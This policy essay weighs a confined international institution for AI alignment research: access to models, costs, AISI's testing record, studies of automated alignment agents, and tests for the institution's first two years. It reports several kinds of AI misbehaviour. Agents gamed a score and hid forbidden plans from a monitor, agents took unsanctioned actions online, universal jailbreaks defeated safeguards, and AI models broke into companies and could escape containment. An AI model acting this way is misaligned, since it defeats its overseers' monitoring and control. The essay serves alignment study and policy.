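Inspectors can also look for signs of leaks without setting traps. They should be suspicious if outside models trained just below the legal limit suddenly improve soon after the institution makes a secret discovery, or if a company drops a line of research that the institution has privately found to be useless. Either could be a coincidence, because good researchers often reach the same idea independently, but several cases involving the same company or country would justify an investigation.

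Auditors who suspect a leak should tell the member states quickly, even if this embarrasses the institution. Only the states can lower the training threshold to make up for a stolen method, or search for chips that may be running a stolen model.

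## Judging whether the institution could do useful safety research

The rules on voting, project approval and secrecy cost money and slow research. They are worth having only if the institution produces alignment research that the world would not get otherwise. Confinement would also take research-capable AI away from the companies' safety teams, which already do useful work with it, so the institution would have to outperform the teams it replaces.

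To do useful safety research, the institution needs strong models, a lot of computing power, and skilled staff who are free to say that a popular method doesn't work. Its members can buy the computing power, but good models and good researchers are harder to get. Staff at a secretive monopoly also find it hard to disagree openly.

### Where the models would come from

The members could let the institution train its own models, require companies to hand theirs over, or merge the companies into it.

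Training a leading model itself would make the institution independent, but this is the slowest and most expensive choice. The institution would also need special permission from its members, because training such a model is capabilities research.

Having developers hand over their models is much cheaper. A law could require each developer to deliver its strongest models within, say, 30 days of finishing them. To learn how a fault arises, though, researchers need the training data, the versions of the model saved during training, and some of the engineers who know its quirks, as well as the final weights.

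The institution would also run out of new models to study if the treaty stopped everyone else from training stronger ones. It would then have to study older models until its members let it build new ones. This would do little harm to its research for the first few years, because existing models already deceive and flatter people, and nobody can reliably prevent that.

A merger would give the institution the models, the tools and their builders all at once. But most of those people have spent their careers in capabilities research, and the institution's suppliers could more easily capture it. For an institution that only does alignment research, a compulsory handover, with engineers lent for short periods, seems the best choice.

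### Money and staff

The most detailed cost estimate comes from a European plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, Centre for Future Generations, 2025). It puts the cost of the laboratory at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. AI chips last about four years on average, so members would soon have to pay for much of the hardware again.

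Existing public bodies work on a far smaller scale than leading AI companies. In its October 2026 budget, the British government gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about $160 million at the exchange rate in The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package*. The same article puts Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses at more than $12 billion, but it gives no source for that figure, so it is only a rough guide.

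| Who | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, additional money | £120 million (about $160 million) | From the October 2026 budget |
| European laboratory, estimate by Petropoulos and colleagues | €30–35 billion | First three years |
| Anthropic, operating expenses | More than $12 billion | 2025 |
| Microsoft, planned spending on infrastructure | $80 billion | 2025 |

At that rate, Anthropic spent as much as AISI's new funding about every five days. The European laboratory would spend €10–12 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic did in 2025, and Anthropic has grown a lot since.

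An institution that only studied existing models would need much less money. Petropoulos and colleagues budget mostly for data centres because they want to build general-purpose AI that can compete with the leading models. Their plan leaves €5–10 billion over three years for everything else, including staff. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100 chips would have cost about $310 million, and they could run a great many alignment experiments on existing models.

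A small budget also makes a public body dependent on gifts. In the same British budget, OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new biosecurity programme, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. That is more than AISI's new funding, and the companies can decide whether to offer credits again.

Hiring may be harder than buying chips. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that public bodies often have rigid pay scales. The European Union's AI Office had particular trouble finding a lead scientific adviser, whereas AISI quickly overcame bureaucratic obstacles. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to attract the best people because nobody else could offer the same resources. A monopoly would have that advantage, but secrecy and bans on later jobs would put some researchers off. The share of job offers that good candidates accept would soon show which effect is stronger.

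### What a public institute has managed so far

AISI is the closest working example. It is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests the leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It has no monopoly, and companies show it their models voluntarily.

In December 2025, AISI published the results of two years of testing, which Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises. AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but it took them longer with newer models. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safety rules on almost any request, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Models could also complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years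 earlier.

Such tests let developers fix weaknesses before release and give governments a warning of what is coming. But testing safeguards is only a small part of alignment research, and it doesn't show how to build a model that would behave well without them.

AISI does some of that deeper work too. Its researchers publish on alignment, and in 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that began with £15 million. Most of the work it has funded is too recent to judge.

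Even specialists find it hard to keep agents under control. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet.

AISI's biggest setback came from its dependence on other organisations' models. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, AISI had not tested it. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

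Later that month, news outlets reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Earlier in the year, the US government had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Such an order would be even worse for a multinational laboratory, because much of its own staff could no longer use the models they were studying.

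The US government reversed its request in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

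AISI's record is good evidence that a government can hire capable people and measure AI well, but weaker evidence that a public body can solve alignment, because AISI has never had the money or the control over models to try. A treaty-backed institution should have a legal right to models and hold copies in its own data centres, so that it doesn't lose access whenever a government changes its policy.

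### What AI researchers can do when there is a score

The institution's main advantage would be its right to run large numbers of automated researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), working largely at Anthropic, ran the best test so far of how much such researchers would help with alignment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and helping with harmful requests after a jailbreak. They then asked teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train these failures out of small models with roughly two to seven billion weights.

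For each failure, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings on a forum.

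The score came from three to five public tests of the same failure. On each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the new method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed (70 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or half, of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is found by multiplying them together and taking a root, so an agent couldn't succeed by excelling at one test and ignoring the others. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

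The agents raised the scores for all ten failures. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases, they reduced the failure in conversations that an auditing program had designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

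That comparison gives the agents an advantage. The people submitted an idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing results, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues say it is not a direct comparison. Another 60 runs tested human guidance more fairly. Half the agents started from a human idea and half chose their own direction, and both groups did about equally well.

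Each agent cost about $4 an hour in computing to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most 5 × 48 × $4 = $960, not counting the chip that trained the small models. That is less than the $1,200 cost of one human researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what the institution would do. They asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best version, which needed only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an alignment audit. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. But Sonnet had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, which covers only the ten failures, so the result doesn't mean that the two versions were almost equally safe. Only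 Anthropic could have run this experiment, because nobody else has the early version of the model.

Reviewers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. At the same rate, an institution that ran 5,000 experiments a week would have about 120 cases of cheating to catch each week. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an AI more eager for reward could be harder to catch.

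### What they can't yet do without one

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) got a very different result with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and those researchers, some of whom work at AISI, judged what the agents produced.

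One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables and spreadsheets is receiving data that no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own thinking and further credit for experiments. It could search the internet, use several AI reviewers and delegate work to other agents.

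The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the surveys of earlier research and found a few minor results interesting. The agents also handled nearly all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken software, and a person had to fix only one bug. But the agents made little progress on the research questions.

The agents mostly showed poor judgement. They started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human authors, but listed the serious ones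 among numerous trivial ones.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges, who had their own favourite answers, knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failings, so the software around the first model probably didn't cause them. Companies have since released stronger models, so the rejections are evidence of what AI could do in the summer of 2026 and may not apply to later models.

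The two experiments are consistent with each other. Chen and colleagues' agents could see from a score after half an hour whether an idea had worked, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and did so badly. An institution that opened with models like these could automate much of the work on failures that people already know how to measure, but it would still need human researchers to find new failures and decide which evidence matters.

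### Mistakes that nobody notices

AI can also mislead an institution without trying to sabotage it, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding what a model's good behaviour in a test implies about its behaviour in the world. AI trained on human approval learns to produce work that looks right to its judges, so its remaining mistakes are likely to be ones they miss.

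AI agents may also make some mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might save a test for hidden disloyalty in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human reviewer who checked only the experiment's logic could easily overlook the name.

Combining test results can also make the staff too confident that a model is safe, because the tests may all fail for the same reason. Suppose ten tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all fail when it is, the chance is at least 5%. Adding more tests that rely on the same assumption would not lower the chance below 5%. If copies of one AI design all the tests, the copies are quite likely to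 share such an assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, both unproven. Researchers could train AI on research tasks that people can check and hope that it applies the same standards to tasks they can't. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, although it is unclear how to combine the smaller judgements when they share assumptions.

Confinement would help because an institution without competitors can take years to look for mistakes. But confinement doesn't provide the usual way of finding them, which is to use a theory in practice and see what goes wrong. If the institution wrongly decides that a powerful model is safe, people may find out only after releasing it.

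### Would AI that could do the hard parts be too dangerous?

Scher and colleagues, who want a halt for everyone, think relying on AI for alignment research is an irresponsible gamble. They accept that it might work if developers were far more careful than they are today. But aligning superintelligence looks difficult, so early AI with human-level abilities might not solve the problems quickly. More capable AI would have a better chance, but it would also be more likely to cause a catastrophe if it were poorly aligned. They think researchers would struggle to show that such an AI was trustworthy, or that they could safely get useful work from it if it wasn't.

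People who favour continued research on controlled AI reply that alignment research needs more than time. More capable models can do more of the work and are better test subjects. The research also needs computing power, money and talent, all of which a strict ban on AI research would reduce. Scher and colleagues admit that a halt might not last long enough for people to finish the work without AI help.

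The two sides would have to agree on estimates like the ones in this example. Suppose that people would need 30 years to solve alignment without AI, and that each year there is a 3% chance that the international agreement collapses and the race resumes. The chance that the agreement lasts 30 years is 0.97^30, or 40%. Suppose also that AI makes the parts of the work with a clear score ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest. If half of the work has a clear score, the project takes 15 + 1.5 = 16.5 years, and the agreement has a 60% chance of lasting that long.

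| Share of the work with a clear score | Years needed | Chance that the agreement lasts | Highest acceptable risk from using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 30 | 40% | – |
| One fifth | 24.6 | 47% | 15% |
| One half | 16.5 | 60% | 34% |
| Four fifths | 8.4 | 77% | 48% |

The last column shows how high the total risk of an AI catastrophe inside the institution could be before using AI was no better than doing without it. The calculation treats a collapse of the agreement as being as bad as an AI catastrophe, which is too pessimistic, since some races might end well. Although all the inputs are invented, the table shows that AI help is worth a substantial risk if much of alignment research can be clearly scored, and a far smaller risk if most of it can't. People who think the agreement would almost never collapse should accept hardly any risk.

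Some recent evidence supports Scher and colleagues. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies, while the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at open-ended research. If this pattern continues, AI will be very good at escaping by the time it has good research judgement. But the break-ins happened during hacking tests with poor containment, and better engineering could have prevented several of them.

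The dispute matters less in the institution's first years than later. The institution could begin with models that companies already run every day, use them on problems whose results can be scored, and leave the hard judgements to people. This would add little danger if containment were better than it was in 2026. Scher and colleagues' objection applies fully once the staff ask for a stronger model because the current ones can't do the hard parts of the research. The members should not grant that request merely because the easier work went well.

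### How much centralising would slow the work

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single one. This is a serious drawback for an institution that produces only research.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that confinement would do little harm to research on problems with a clear score. Their agents did better with central coordination. In a trial on sycophancy, the system closed 23% of the gap when the agents could read each other's results and 17% when they couldn't, though each version ran only once. Agents that explored a wider range of ideas didn't score higher, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

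They also showed how quickly AI agents doing research converge on the same ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique, which was already prominent in published research. When Chen and colleagues made agents submit only unusual ideas, the winning method did much better in open-ended audits for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy. Variety can therefore help or hurt on any single problem, but a field that always follows the usual approach will miss cases where another works much better.

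Variety probably matters more for open-ended questions, where researchers can't tell from a score that they have all chosen the wrong approach. If one director chose all the projects and one AI model designed all the experiments, a mistaken idea could go uncorrected for years. In an open field, a rival group would have a reason to challenge it.

The institution could recover some of this variety. Petropoulos and colleagues would give individual programme directors wide freedom over their research and let them work with outside universities and companies. A network of three laboratories would let groups compete, especially if they used models from different developers. The members could reserve perhaps a tenth of the computing power for safe projects that most reviewers consider mistaken, and keep paying outside researchers, as AISI does through the Alignment Project, to work on weaker models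 that anyone may use.

None of this would fully replace an open field, since outsiders couldn't use the strongest AI. Centralising is worth that loss if the institution gives alignment research enough extra computing power and time to make faster progress than scattered groups would in a race, which members can check.

### Tests for the first two years

Scher and colleagues would want a track record of many years and broad expert agreement that the methods work before states lifted a halt. Two years is too short for that, but long enough to find out whether the institution is worth keeping. The members should agree on the tests before the institution opens, and outsiders should run them. The pass marks below are suggestions the members could adjust.

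| Test | Deadline | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | 6 months | Staff can run every leading model, with its training records, within 30 days of its completion |
| Known failures | 12 months | On 8 of 10 failures that outsiders choose, at least half of the improvement survives further training |
| Forecasts | 18 months | Of 100 predictions made with 90% confidence, at least 84 come true |
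| Open-ended research | 24 months | Human experts accept at least 5 of 20 papers that AI researchers write on unpublished questions |
| Comparison with outsiders | 24 months | Judges who don't know the source prefer the institution's work on most of the shared problems |

The test on known failures would fill a gap in the work of Chen and colleagues, who didn't check whether their improvements lasted through the extensive further training on other tasks that developers normally give a model. Outsiders should choose the failures only after the institution has settled on its methods. Otherwise the staff could prepare for those ten failures and learn little about others.

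The forecasts would test judgement, which Bowkis and colleagues consider the weakest point. Before examining a new model, the staff would predict how it will behave and state how confident they are as a percentage. If their confidence is justified, about 90 of every 100 predictions made with 90% confidence should come true. If the predictions are independent, fewer than 84 would come true by bad luck only about 2% of the time, so a result that low would mean the staff are probably overconfident. Members should choose predictions about many different models and faults, since a single wrong assumption could make a whole group of similar predictions fail.

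For the test of open-ended research, outsiders could repeat Kirgis and colleagues' method with 20 alignment papers instead of two papers on mixed subjects. They should also mix good human papers with bad ones and ask the institution's AI reviewers to sort them. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their AI reviewers recognised bad work or rated all work poorly, because both papers they studied were bad.

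To test whether the institution's exclusive access to strong AI helps, members could give the same ten problems to the institution and to several university groups that use only weaker models, and record what each spends. If the universities do nearly as well for a tenth of the money, the exclusive access isn't contributing much.

Whether staff are free to disagree is harder to measure, but members could look for evidence. If staff work honestly for two years, they should disprove some of the institution's own claims. Members could count how often that happened, and check who found each mistake and whether that person still works there. They could also pay a small team to write the strongest case against every major safety finding, and publish it next to the finding unless it must stay secret.

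The members should also decide in advance how to respond to each failure. If companies or governments keep holding back models, the members should enforce the handover before spending more on staff. If the forecasts are poor, they should refuse every request for a stronger model until the forecasts improve. If results are good on known failures but poor on open-ended questions, the members would be justified in continuing, with people in charge of the research. If the institution can't beat the outside groups after two years, the members should let its permission to run research-capable AI expire and spend the money on those groups instead.
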